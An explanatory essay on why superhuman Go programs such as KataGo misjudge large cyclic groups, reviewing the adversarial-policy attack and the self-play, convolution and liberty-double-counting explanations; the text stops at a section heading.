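# Why superhuman Go networks misjudge cyclic groups

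## Cyclic groups in Go and the error the networks make

In Go, a cyclic group is a group of stones that forms a loop around other stones, usually the opponent's. Go programs have outplayed the best humans since 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one, and they have become much stronger since. The strongest programs still misjudge cyclic groups. They rate such a group as safe while the opponent closes in on it, play elsewhere, and then lose a group that a human with a few months' experience might well have saved. The group is often big enough to decide the game.

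The weakness became widely known through a team that trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, a strong open-source program by David Wu. Most of the later experiments also use KataGo. Researchers still dispute why a network that plays so well makes this mistake. One proposed explanation is self-play, the practice of training a program on games against itself, because such games rarely contain large loops. Another is that the networks learned a way of counting that goes wrong around a loop. The third is convolution, a network design in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points of the board.

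### The rules that matter here

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones do not move once placed. At the end, the winner is the player whose stones and enclosed empty points cover more of the board.

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the grid form a *chain*; diagonal contact does not count. The empty points next to a chain are its *liberties*. Each point counts once, however many stones of the chain it touches. The opponent captures a chain by occupying its last liberty, and the whole chain then comes off the board. *Group* is a looser term for stones of one colour, in one chain or several, that are linked closely enough to live or die together.

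An *eye* is an empty space that a group encloses. Under most rules, a player may not make a move that leaves their own chain without liberties unless the move captures something. So an opponent can play into a one-point eye only when it is the group's last liberty. The opponent can never reduce a group with two separate eyes to its last liberty, because filling either eye is illegal while the other is open. Players call a group that can't be captured *alive*.

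A surrounded group that cannot make two eyes can survive only by capturing some of the stones around it. Often those stones lack two eyes too, and the two groups are then in a *capturing race*, where each player tries to fill the other group's liberties first. Players work out who will win by counting liberties. In the simplest case, the group with more liberties wins, and if the counts are equal, whoever moves first wins.

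### A loop in a race

Here is a small cyclic group in such a race. X is a black stone, O is a white stone, and the letters mark the four empty points. The top row is the edge of the board. White's outer stones connect to safe white stones outside the diagram.

```
O O a b O O O
O X X X X X O
O X c O O X O
O X O d O X O
O X O O O X O
O X X X X X O
O O O O O O O
```

Black's sixteen stones form a closed loop around seven white ones. The loop has three liberties, a, b and c. The white stones inside have two, c and d. Point d is an eye for White, but one eye is not enough to live, and neither group can escape.

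Suppose Black moves first and plays c. The inner white stones now have only one liberty, d. Black's loop still has two, a and b, so White needs two moves to capture it but has time for only one. White plays a. Black then captures all seven white stones by playing d, which is legal because it fills their last liberty. The loop now encloses enough empty space to make two eyes even if White moves next, so it is alive.

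If Black plays that first move elsewhere on the board, White plays a. Black can still try c, but White then plays b, which takes the loop's last liberty and captures seventeen black stones. Black's other replies also fail, so Black loses the whole group by playing elsewhere for one turn.

A human player gets this right by checking what the surrounded loop can capture. The stones inside are short of liberties, and capturing them removes one of the attackers and makes room for eyes. The ring shape plays no part in this reasoning. If White had a stone at the loop's bottom right corner in place of Black's, the black stones would still form one chain but no longer a closed loop, and every liberty count and the right move would stay the same. The loops in the games against KataGo are much larger and take longer to capture, but the program loses in the same way, by continuing to play elsewhere while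 it could still save its group.

### How the programs choose a move

KataGo and similar programs follow the approach of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, and combine a neural network with a search. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) liken the network to intuition and the search to simulation in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*.

The network takes in a position and returns a *policy*, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and a *value estimate*, which predicts who will win. KataGo plays at roughly the level of a weak professional when it uses the policy alone.

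The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Players measure its effort in *visits*, the number of positions it examines before a move. Each addition begins at the current position and walks down the tree. When it is the program's own turn at a position x, the walk goes to the next position c with the highest score on this formula:

V(c) + α · P(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

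V(c) is the average value estimate over everything the search has examined below c. P(c) is the policy's probability for the move that leads to c, S is the number of positions examined in a branch, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far. The second favours moves that the policy gives a high probability and the search has hardly tried. At the opponent's turns, the walk uses the mirror image of the formula and picks what looks worst for the program. When the visits run out, the program usually plays the move with the largest branch.

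Until a line of play reaches the end of the game, the search relies entirely on the network's outputs. Averaging corrects a value estimate that is wrong in one position if the estimates for the next few are right, but it doesn't help when they are all wrong in the same direction until the stones are captured. The search then has to reach the capture itself, which is harder when the policy gives low probabilities to the moves that lead there.

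The program trains by playing games against itself. After each batch of games, an update moves the policy towards the moves that the search preferred and the value estimate towards the actual results. The better network improves the search, which supplies better targets for the next update. By 2022, KataGo had run this loop for about 57 million games, without using any human games.

### The attack

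In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) applied this method to KataGo. They trained an *adversary* in games against a fixed copy of KataGo, the *victim*. The adversary's search used the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. The adversary started with random play against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger version whenever it won often enough.

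Their first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, a trick that works only under the scoring rules for computer play. The team patched KataGo against this trick and trained a second adversary, which built loops. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo and less than 2% as many games. In its matches, it searched only 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
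|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

These results are for the strongest well-tested KataGo network of 2022, without the patch. KataGo's training has included some cyclic positions since December of that year. Wang and colleagues estimate that this network becomes stronger than the best humans at around 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware. The win rates in the last two rows come from fifty games each and could easily be off by ten percentage points, but the adversary won well over half the games at every setting.

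The adversary beats KataGo, which beats every professional, yet it is a weak player. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points with Black and by 65.5 with White. The team also put it on KGS, an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games against the public and settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. In Scientific American, Wu described strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

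In one game that the team's expert analysed, KataGo played Black and searched 1,600 visits per move. The adversary's opening was so poor that KataGo's value estimate passed 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began a small square of stones in one quarter of the board, a group that any player would call dead. KataGo surrounded it with a loop of stones, and from move 74 the adversary began surrounding the loop in turn, which took over a hundred moves. Until the adversary's move 189, KataGo could have saved the loop and won by a huge margin, with moves the analyst thought trivial for a human of KataGo's usual strength. After that move KataGo could no longer save it, though the game went on for another 109 moves.

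For most of such a game, KataGo's network typically estimates its own side's chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate then drops sharply, often only one move before the capture, though in some games it fluctuates widely for a while first. The adversary's own estimates are less confident and change much more slowly.

A win for KataGo is poor evidence that its network judged the loop correctly. The analyst also went through ten games that the adversary had lost, and all ten contained a loop or a loop with one stone missing. In four, the adversary could have captured the loop immediately or on its next turn but failed to. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement, but mostly with moves that a player far ahead would make anyway to tidy up.

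### What an explanation has to fit

Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo share KataGo's fault. Wang and colleagues ran their adversary against both programs at superhuman settings, without retraining it. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These win rates are low, but the best human professionals almost never beat either program, and the adversary was handicapped because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's.

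Humans have done better with the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and an amateur player, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, a version of KataGo set up by other people. He won again after giving it nine free stones at the start, a lead that would let a professional beat any opponent. He also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, a strong Chinese program. The evidence is weaker for Golaxy, another Chinese program. In an online discussion of the paper, Tony Wang shared a video in which Golaxy and FineArt both misjudge prepared cyclic positions. The team had not checked the video at the time, and misjudging a prepared position does not show that a program would lose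 a game played from the opening.

Wu had noticed the problem before the attack. Posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, he recalled testing ELF and Leela Zero a couple of years earlier and finding that both had great trouble with cyclic groups. After the attack, he tried test positions on these two and MiniGo, and all three networks misjudged them badly, in the same way as KataGo's. He suspects that the adversary has low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF mostly because nobody had trained it against them.

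This agreement is good evidence that the error does not come from a bug in KataGo's code or an accident of one training run. It does much less to distinguish between the three accounts, because Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo all reimplement AlphaZero and so share both self-play and convolution. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) also found the error in a Go program built on a transformer, so it is not limited to convolutional networks.

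The error also appears only when the loop is large and closed. The ring of stones around a one-point eye is a loop too, and the networks handle these small loops, which are common in every game, without difficulty. Wu reports, in a comment on the explainer *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, that across many positions the misjudgement goes away when he edits the board to break the large loop, even if the stones inside stay fully surrounded. This is the edit described above for the diagram, where a white stone at the corner opens the ring without freeing the stones inside. Whether most of the loop's liberties lie inside or outside makes no difference. The dependence on a large, closed loop is the most informative of the facts, since it rules out several natural explanations, such as a general weakness at capturing races or at fights over shared liberties. Board size fits the pattern,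 as the adversary builds loops and wins games only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger, but this is weaker evidence because a small board makes any encirclement harder.

The networks err by overrating the safety of the loop. The evidence for this direction may be skewed, because an adversary that learns only from winning will find the mistakes that lose games. A network that sometimes mistook a safe loop for a doomed one would waste a move on defence and probably win anyway, so the adversary's games would hardly show that error. Even so, an estimate that stays above 99% for a hundred moves does not look like random error around the right answer.

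Longer search reduces the error but does not eliminate it. Wang and colleagues took ten positions from lost games, each the victim's last chance to win, and had KataGo search them with increasing numbers of visits. At the original 1,600 visits it chose a losing move in all ten. At 5,000 visits it found the right move in two, and at 500,000 in eight. Those games were against an earlier version of the adversary. The final version had trained against deeper search and set longer traps, with an average of 8.4 moves between the victim's last chance and the capture, up from 6.4. The team then picked five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move and gave it a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five. This would be expected if the value estimate stays wrong until just before the capture, since each extra move before the capture multiplies the number of lines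 the search has to examine.

Even weak players avoid this error, and they do so without searching millions of positions. Tseng and colleagues remark that amateurs readily learn the shape that the best programs fail to represent. Anyone who can count the liberties of a chain can count those of a loop, and beginners know to stop after going round once without being taught.

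## The case that self-play is the cause

A program that learns only from its own games can keep any mistake that goes unpunished in them. Misjudging cyclic groups might go unpunished for two reasons. Large cyclic groups may be so rare that errors about them have almost no effect on training, in which case the remedy is more games that contain them. Or the opponent, as a copy of the same program, may also misjudge the group as safe and so never attack it. That would call for a different opponent.

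### How rarely a loop decides a game

Wu thinks that large cyclic groups that aren't already safe for some other reason probably occur in less than 0.1% of natural games. As far as he can tell, a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years and is then usually news among Go commentators. These are impressions rather than counts, and KataGo's games against itself may differ from professional ones. His indirect evidence is that when KataGo's training run began to start a few tenths of a percent of its games from cyclic positions, the network's judgement of many of them changed dramatically within two months. He infers that such positions had been much rarer in training before the change.

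The network learns nothing from many of the loops that do arise, because the group is alive anyway. The best-known case is the *two-headed dragon*. An eye is *false* if the stones around it belong to separate chains, one of which the opponent can threaten to capture, so that the owner has to fill the eye to save it. Two false eyes are normally not enough to live, but a group does live if it consists of two chains that meet at both false eyes and so form a loop. Each chain then has both eye points as liberties, and the opponent can fill neither. A network that overrates every loop will be right about this one by luck, and the result of the game will confirm its judgement. Wu recalls in his forum post as lightvector that AlphaZero-type programs nevertheless misjudged two-headed dragons frequently. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread started by the player RobertJasiek, he dates the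 discovery of the weakness to about 2020 or 2021.

A hypothetical example shows how little these errors can add to the training penalty. Suppose the value estimate runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, and training penalises the squared difference between the estimate and the result. Suppose also that a cyclic group decides one game in 10,000, and that the network is completely wrong in that game, predicting +1 when the result is −1. The squared error in that game is (1 − (−1))² = 4, which adds 4 / 10,000 = 0.0004 to the average over all games.

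For comparison, the best possible estimate at the start of an even game is 0, and the squared error there is 1 whoever wins. A logarithmic penalty is harsher on confident mistakes, but the average is still small. When a player loses after the network gave it a 99% chance of winning, the penalty is −ln(0.01), or about 4.6, which averages out at 0.00046 per game. A slight improvement in judging ordinary openings would reduce the average error by more than completely correcting the network's judgement of loops.

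Learning about loops may also make a network slightly weaker in self-play games. KataGo's developers once released a set of networks trained on unusual positions from outside self-play. In the notes to KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, they caution that these networks might be slightly weaker in games among themselves, perhaps because they had to learn shapes that rarely arise in those games. If so, ordinary training discourages learning such shapes, since it rewards only what wins self-play games.

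One in 10,000 of KataGo's 57 million games is still 5,700, far more decisive loops than any human sees in a lifetime. KataGo therefore had examples to learn from. If self-play is the cause, either those examples had too little influence compared with everything else the network was learning, or most of them didn't reveal an error because neither player attacked the loop.

### An opponent with the same misjudgement

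Suppose that one network plays both sides, and that Black has a large loop which White could capture with accurate play. The network's value estimate treats the loop as safe whichever side it is playing. To capture it, White would have to surround the loop from outside, which took the adversary over a hundred moves in the game described above. Most of those moves gain little unless the capture succeeds, so the policy gives them low probabilities, the search finds no benefit in them, and White plays elsewhere. The loop survives and Black wins. The next update then moves the value estimate towards this result, which it had already predicted.

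The network learns to predict who will win a game between two copies of itself. In such a game a cyclic group is safe, so the prediction is correct. It is wrong only against an opponent who attacks the group.

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest that a program may explore too little if its only opponent has the same strength and reasons in the same way. It may then get stuck in a local equilibrium, where neither side gains by small changes to its play. The program could settle on a way of judging groups that works when it plays itself but fails badly on cyclic groups. They reach this view by elimination, after finding the error in a network without convolution. They call self-play a likely remaining candidate, but they did not test it by changing the opponent.

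KataGo's self-play is more varied than this simple picture. Tseng and colleagues list training settings that include handicap games, games that branch off from earlier ones, random changes to the points White receives for moving second, and opening moves taken straight from the policy. These produce unusual positions, but the same network still plays both sides, and an occasional odd move won't surround a loop, because that takes dozens of moves with a common purpose. Another listed setting may even help preserve the error. KataGo searches less in self-play when one side is winning, so if the network wrongly rates a game as decided, there is probably less chance of correcting the mistake.

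This also makes it harder to treat rarity as a separate cause. If neither side attacks loops, loops will rarely decide a game, however often they appear on the board. The misjudgement could therefore cause some of the rarity.

### Convergence in theory and in practice

There is a mathematical reason to expect better from self-play. Game theorists measure how badly a strategy can fail by its *exploitability*, which is what its worst possible opponent gains beyond the result of perfect play:

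exploitability(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v

Here π is the strategy under test, σ is any strategy an opponent might use, and u(σ, π) is the opponent's average result, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1. The average result when both sides play perfectly is v, which is zero by symmetry if the players take each colour equally often. The adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so its average result was 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946. KataGo's exploitability at that setting is therefore at least about 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. It may be higher, because another opponent might do better.

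Wang and colleagues point out that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by switching to another strategy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability. The oldest of these methods is fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951. In each round, each player works out the best reply to the average of the opponent's past play.

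Rock-paper-scissors shows why the averaging matters. A player who replies only to the opponent's latest strategy moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and never improves, because each new strategy always loses to the next. A player who replies to the whole history also switches between the three, but the overall frequencies approach one third each, a mixture that no opponent can beat on average.

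KataGo's training does not meet the conditions for this proof. Fictitious play needs the best reply among all strategies, in a game with around 10^172 possible positions, whereas each KataGo update moves the network slightly towards the moves found by its search. KataGo also plays against its current network, not an average of all its past ones. It does train on a window of recent games, which grows as training goes on, but in those games a network was playing a copy of itself. An unexploitable player also needs a good answer in any position that an opponent can steer the game towards, but self-play gives the network practice only in positions that its own moves lead to.

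Some theorists hoped this would matter less at the top of a game like Go. They argued that results become more *transitive* as players improve, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. The adversary is a counterexample, since it beats KataGo but loses to a novice. In the online discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a member of the attack team said that some multi-agent learning researchers consider it textbook knowledge that naive self-play can leave a program exploitable.

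The theory therefore makes it unsurprising that KataGo has some serious weakness, but it doesn't explain why that weakness involves loops. Wang and colleagues expect self-play to find and remove exploits that are easy to discover, and the cyclic attack may have lasted so long because it was hard to discover. The adversary was rewarded only for beating KataGo, yet around 220 million training steps it was targeting large groups with few liberties, most of which were not loops. It began to rely mainly on loops at about 270 million steps, halfway through its 545 million steps of training, and it struggled against opponents that used search until nearly 500 million. A copy of KataGo that evaluates the loop as safe is much less likely to find the attack.

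### Losses that grow with strength

If self-play never corrects the error, more self-play should not help. Tseng and colleagues tested this with their transformer and a control, a small convolutional network trained in the same way. They played versions of both networks saved during training against two cyclic adversaries, the original one from the attack on KataGo and one they had fine-tuned against the finished transformer.

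Both networks became vulnerable to both adversaries early in training, and the adversaries' win rates showed no sign of falling afterwards. Among the saved versions of the networks, the stronger players were more vulnerable to the original adversary, both at one visit per move and at 256.

The team enlarged the transformer twice, from four layers to eight and then to sixteen. Each time, they gave the larger network random weights and first trained it on self-play games from its smaller predecessors. The adversaries' win rates dropped at each switch, then climbed back quickly during this first stage, before the larger network had played any games of its own. So a network can acquire the weakness from recorded self-play games without playing against itself, which fits the view that something is missing from the games.

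However, a rising number of losses does not prove that the network's judgement is getting worse. Wang and colleagues' Go expert noticed this when he reviewed games against a very early version of KataGo. At around 220 million steps, the adversary's win rate was falling against this version while it was improving against later networks. He did not think the early version saw the trap. It often made needless defensive moves when it was far ahead, and some of these happened to save the large group. Human beginners do the same because they can't tell when a defence is necessary. Tseng and colleagues remark that some beginners also rush to capture stones that are already lost, which accidentally takes those stones away from an adversary. They stop once they learn that the moves are wasted.

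A program might therefore lose more games to the attack because it has become efficient, with no change in how it judges loops. The choice of adversary could also make later networks look more vulnerable, since an attack trained on strong networks may work badly against weak ones. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the attack on the latest KataGo network also worked against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but much less well against the very early one. Comparing every saved version's value estimates on the same cyclic positions would be a better test of whether the judgement itself deteriorates. The win rates do support the narrower claim that ordinary self-play made these networks stronger for hundreds of millions of steps without removing the weakness.

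### Games that start from rare positions

KataGo's developers knew well before the attack that self-play leaves gaps. *Updates and a New Run*, a Jane Street post about KataGo's early development, lists large-scale fights and blind spots for unusual shapes among the known weaknesses of superhuman Go programs. The developers suspected that these weaknesses came partly from too little exploration of some strategies.

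The post describes an experiment on problem 120 of the Igo Hatsuyoron, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. It involves races between huge groups in which a single liberty matters, and earlier programs almost completely failed to analyze it correctly. The developers took a strong KataGo network and trained it for another week by self-play, starting about 70% of the games from the problem or variations on it. The rest were ordinary games, included to maintain the network's general play. The developers never gave the network the moves that humans thought best.

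By the end, KataGo had rediscovered most of the surprising moves in the human analysis, including one so strange that it appeared only in the last few days. It was sensitive to differences of one liberty in the main fights, and it proposed new moves that changed the expected outcome from a three-point win for Black to a narrow win for White. The training method and kind of network were the same as before, and the main change was where the games began. This is good evidence that a network can fail at a type of position merely because it has not practised it. But the network practised a single problem an enormous amount, so the result is only weak evidence about whether it would do well on a different one.

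Starting some games from chosen positions later became routine. The experimental networks mentioned above used outside positions in 5% to 10% of their games, either as starting points or as "hints" that made the search examine a good but unexpected move in more depth. Tseng and colleagues report that the share was about 14% in later training. One purpose was to teach KataGo the Flying Dagger, an opening sequence so complicated that a player who misses one of several unusual moves falls behind. Another was to improve its analysis of human games, which often contain positions it would not reach by itself.

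This practice is limited for cyclic groups because somebody has to know about a gap before choosing positions to fill it. By his own dating, Wu knew about the problem at least a year before KataGo's training included any positions aimed at the attack. The other 14% evidently did not also correct the error. They did not cause it either, since the transformer has the same error and was trained without these positions, which Tseng and colleagues did not have.

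### What self-play does not explain

Rarity explains why an error goes uncorrected, but not why the network makes this particular one. When a network has little data on a type of position, its estimate depends on what it has learned from other positions. It could have underrated large loops or rated them more or less at random, but it rates them as very safe, so something it learned from ordinary groups must push the estimate up when a group closes into a loop. Wu proposes that the network counts liberties by a method that goes round the loop and counts the same ones again.

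Playing against an identical opponent is a slightly better explanation, but it can only account for why the error persists, not how it began. If neither side attacks cyclic groups in self-play, the groups survive, and a network that learns from results will rate them as safe. This fits the fact that the network overrates their safety. But it requires both sides to misjudge the groups already, because a player who saw the weakness would attack it, and the results would soon correct the estimate.

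Neither version explains why breaking the loop is enough to correct the network's judgement in Wu's edited positions. A very large group that almost closes around trapped enemy stones is probably about as unusual as one that closes completely. If rarity alone caused the error, the network should misjudge both. KataGo also copes with other situations that never arise in self-play, such as the adversary's terrible openings.

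Some other rare situations do defeat KataGo. Tseng and colleagues found a second attack, unrelated to loops, in which KataGo needlessly offers two stones and then can't recapture because of the rule against repeating an earlier position. That rule seldom affects which move is best, so the rarity argument would lead one to expect this kind of weakness. Wang and colleagues describe a different kind of failure, involving *ladders*. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening capture and the other keeps escaping, with hardly any choice of moves, and the outcome depends on stones at the far side of the board. Go programs struggled with ladders even with thousands of visits per move, and KataGo overcame the problem only when its developers supplied the answer as an extra input. Ladders are among the first tactics that beginners learn, and they matter in many ordinary games. A lasting blind spot may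 therefore also come from a calculation that is hard for the network to carry across the board, even if the situation is common.

The elimination argument is weaker than it looks because Tseng and colleagues' transformer shares with KataGo both self-play and the broader approach of fitting a deep network to examples. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning in general might be at fault, and they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would avoid the problem.

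### Training against other opponents

The most direct test of the identical-opponent version would be to keep the network and change who it plays. Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both suggest, as future work, methods that do this, but neither team tried any of them against the cyclic error.

One such method, policy-space response oracles, keeps a growing collection of strategies. It repeatedly works out the best mixture of the strategies collected so far, trains a new strategy to beat that mixture, and adds the new one to the collection. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, used a league in which some members trained only to exploit the others. A similar league for Go would include something like the adversary in training from the beginning. DeepNash, another DeepMind program, is trained to approach an equilibrium without keeping a collection. Its training method adds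 a penalty for moving too far from a reference strategy, which makes the game easier to solve, then updates the reference and solves the game again. DeepNash plays Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a tree of possible games 10^175 times larger than Go's, so size alone should not make the approach impossible for Go.

Computing power is the more practical obstacle. Training a single adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and a league would need many exploiters, which would have to keep up as the main program improved.

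A success would still be hard to interpret, because training against exploiters that build loops changes both the opponent and how often loops appear. Ordinary self-play that starts from cyclic positions would be a useful comparison, since it makes loops common while the same network still plays both sides. KataGo's early progress with such positions suggests that a shared misjudgement does not block learning altogether. Near the capture, a search can reach the end of the line even with a bad value estimate, and the result of the game then contradicts the estimate. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu reports that most of the early improvement was in positions close to the capture, and he expected it to spread backwards to earlier positions over successive networks.

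New opponents might also fail to help if the network can't represent loops in general. A commenter in the discussion where Wu gave his estimate imagines an exploiter that builds loops in the top left corner. The program learns to guard against loops there, so the exploiter moves to another corner. The program adapts again but forgets about the first corner, and this repeats around the board indefinitely. Training against the old exploiters as well would prevent the forgetting, but the program would still be learning about loops one place at a time.

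## The case for a counting rule that fails around a loop

A player who wants to know whether a group is safe counts its eyes and liberties. Wu hypothesizes that the networks have learned a shortcut that gives the right count for nearly every group but far too high a count for a large loop. In the thread where he posts as lightvector, he describes the shortcut as a walk, which he says is a bit of an oversimplification. The walk starts at any stone, follows the group in every direction until it ends, and adds up the eyes or liberties on the way. If the total is two eyes, or more liberties than the neighbouring groups have, the network rates the group as alive. A large loop has no end, so the walk keeps passing the same eyes and liberties and adds them again each time.

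The walk gives the correct count for any group shaped like a tree, which may branch but whose branches never rejoin. Such a group has only one route between any two stones, so a walk in all directions meets each liberty once.

Wu, posting as polytope, gave a fuller version of the theory in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. The blogger had doubted that it fully explained the failure, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has internal liberties. Wu replied that this supports the theory, because the network fails consistently only when there is a large loop.

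He was over 70% confident that the main cause is convolution together with a shortage of data. In his view, convolution makes a counting rule of this kind easy to learn, and the training games contain too few large loops to correct it. He would count this claim as right even if the details of the rule were wrong or other effects played a part, so an experiment could refute the rule without refuting the claim. He made no prediction about whether transformers would do better. The failure of Tseng and colleagues' transformer therefore doesn't contradict him, but it does make convolution less likely to be part of the cause.

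### Counting by passing messages

A convolutional network updates every point of the board at once, rather than following a path from stone to stone. Wu compares this to a game of telephone, because information crosses the board only by passing from neighbour to neighbour over dozens of steps.

Such a network can still carry out the walk if each layer moves partial counts one stone further. In Wu's example, a stone in an east–west row has an empty point to its north. If a count of three liberties arrives from the east, the network adds the stone's own liberty and passes four to the west. If a count of one arrives from the west, it passes two to the east. No count for this group passes to or from an enemy stone to the south.

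To write this as a formula, first assign each liberty to just one of the stones next to it, because an empty point can touch several stones of a chain. Call the number of liberties assigned to stone i ℓ(i). In round t, stone i sends its neighbour j this message:

m_t(i→j) = ℓ(i) + the sum of m_{t−1}(k→i) over all neighbours k of i except j

All messages start at zero, so in the first round each stone sends only its own liberties. The total at stone i is ℓ(i) plus the latest messages from all its neighbours. The exception for j stops a stone sending a neighbour's liberties straight back to it, but those liberties can still return by another route.

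In a line of 20 stones with 6 liberties, bent to fit on the board but never touching itself, liberty counts spread one stone per round. After t rounds, a stone has received the counts from the nearest t stones on each side, or from all the stones on a side if there are fewer than t. The two end stones are the last to receive every count, because a count takes 19 rounds to travel the whole line. After that, every stone's total is 6, and further rounds don't change it because no messages come in from beyond the ends.

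Joining the two ends makes a ring of 20 stones, still with 6 liberties. In round 10, the liberties of the stone directly opposite a given stone reach it from both sides and count twice. By round 20, the messages from each side have covered the entire ring, so the stone's total is its own liberties plus 6 from each side. By round 40, they have covered the ring twice, and the total is its own liberties plus 24. The total keeps rising by 12 every 20 rounds.

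This example illustrates the rule and was not measured in any network. A trained network could weaken the messages as they travel, or stop counting beyond some number, which would lower the totals. But if it does pass counts this way, it will count the same liberties more than once.

An error of this size would decide a capturing race. Against a group with 10 liberties and no complications, the ring should lose even if it moves first. A network that relied on a total of 24 would predict an easy win for the ring and leave it undefended.

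Forty rounds is realistic. According to Wu's paper on KataGo, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the largest network at that time had 20 blocks with two convolutions each. The network that lost to the adversary has 40 blocks, which would allow about 80 rounds.

### One eye counted as two

When the rule counts eyes, one extra count is enough to cause a misjudgment. If the ring of 20 stones has one eye, assigned to one stone as before, the count travels away from that stone in both directions. By round 19, each of the other 19 stones has received it from both sides and has a total of 2. One round later, the first stone has received it back from both sides, and its total is 3. On a line of stones, every stone's total would be 1. So after about one lap the ring appears to have two eyes, which normally makes a group permanently alive. Further laps raise the totals, but the group still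 appears alive.

The eye doesn't have to be finished. Players treat the space under dead enemy stones as room for eyes, and the adversary begins the attack by placing dead-looking stones inside what will become KataGo's loop. A network might well count that space as an eye, or part of one, for the loop. If this partial count passed around the loop and was added again, the total could reach two eyes when the loop had no secure eye.

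*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of how Leela Zero reads ladders, asked whether a mechanism for counting liberties might explain the attack. In response, Wu advised anyone testing the hypothesis to look for miscounted eyes rather than miscounted liberties. He had experimented with the networks' outputs, and everything he saw suggested that the same misjudgement happens with eyes.

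One of his reasons is that strong players often count the moves an opponent would need to capture a group, rather than its literal liberties. Wu calls this number the group's *fighting liberties*. Suppose a group has two liberties. One is an eye, and the other is a point where an enemy stone could be captured at once unless the opponent first plays a connecting move. Capturing the group then takes three moves (the connection, the outside liberty and the eye), so it has three fighting liberties. The number can also depend on which enemy group it is racing against, since a move that delays one opponent may do nothing against another. A researcher who looked inside a network for a plain count of liberties might therefore not find one, even if the network was counting something very similar.

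Another reason is that a high liberty count doesn't always mean a group is safe. A group with twenty liberties usually wins a race against one with five, but it is dead if it has no eyes and no room to make any, and every group around it has two eyes. Training games contain few groups with enormous liberty counts, so they do little to determine how a network responds when double counting produces such a count. The response might vary between networks, or between positions for the same network.

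Eyes are simpler than liberties because the network only has to count to two. In the training games, a group with two or more eyes almost always lives, whatever surrounds it, so a network that wrongly counted two eyes should be very confident in its mistake. This fits the value estimates of over 99% that Wang and colleagues recorded for most of the lost games. An inflated liberty count could also produce such estimates, but less reliably.

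### The liberty counts in KataGo's input

KataGo's network receives some liberty counts as input, so it doesn't have to work them out from the stones. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu lists the network's inputs, three of which mark the stones that have exactly one, two or three liberties. The program computes these marks before the network runs, so they are just as accurate for a loop as for any other chain. There are no marks for four or more liberties.

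Two further inputs show each player's *pass-alive* area. KataGo's rules page defines a pass-alive group as one that the opponent could not capture even with unlimited moves in a row. A group with two completed eyes normally qualifies. In the middle of the game, most groups that good players call alive do not qualify, because their owners would still have to answer some attacks.

That leaves the network to estimate liberty counts above three, the number of moves actually needed to fill those liberties, and the eyes of any group that is not yet pass-alive. If the network miscounts around a loop, the error should involve one of these estimates.

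The simplest version of the hypothesis, that the network fails to detect when a loop is nearly out of liberties, now looks unlikely. Networks that don't receive liberty counts as an input, such as Leela Zero, can miss that a large, sprawling group is short of liberties. Before the attack, Wu tried adding the counts, and as far as he could tell, these blind spots disappeared entirely. Yet KataGo receives the counts and still misjudges large loops, as Leela Zero does without them. The error probably involves something that the inputs don't supply.

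KataGo's evaluation often changes only one move before the capture, which supports the same explanation. In many games the loop must by then have gone down to three liberties and then two, with the correct number in the network's input each time. The late change is less surprising if the network evaluates the loop as though it had two eyes. A living group with two one-point eyes and no outside liberties has exactly two liberties, and can keep them for the rest of the game. But a group with two eyes can't have only one liberty, so the input marking one liberty would be the first to clearly contradict that evaluation.

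This is an inference from the list of inputs, and a drop in confidence at the last moment is weak evidence for it, because an immediate capture should be easy to recognise on any theory. The confidence at two and three liberties is harder to explain. Overcounting liberties could still make KataGo lose the game at an earlier stage. On average, its last chance came 8.4 moves before the capture. Only about half of those moves were the adversary's, so the loop may still have had around four liberties at that point, just outside the range that the inputs cover.

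### Why training might settle for the cheaper rule

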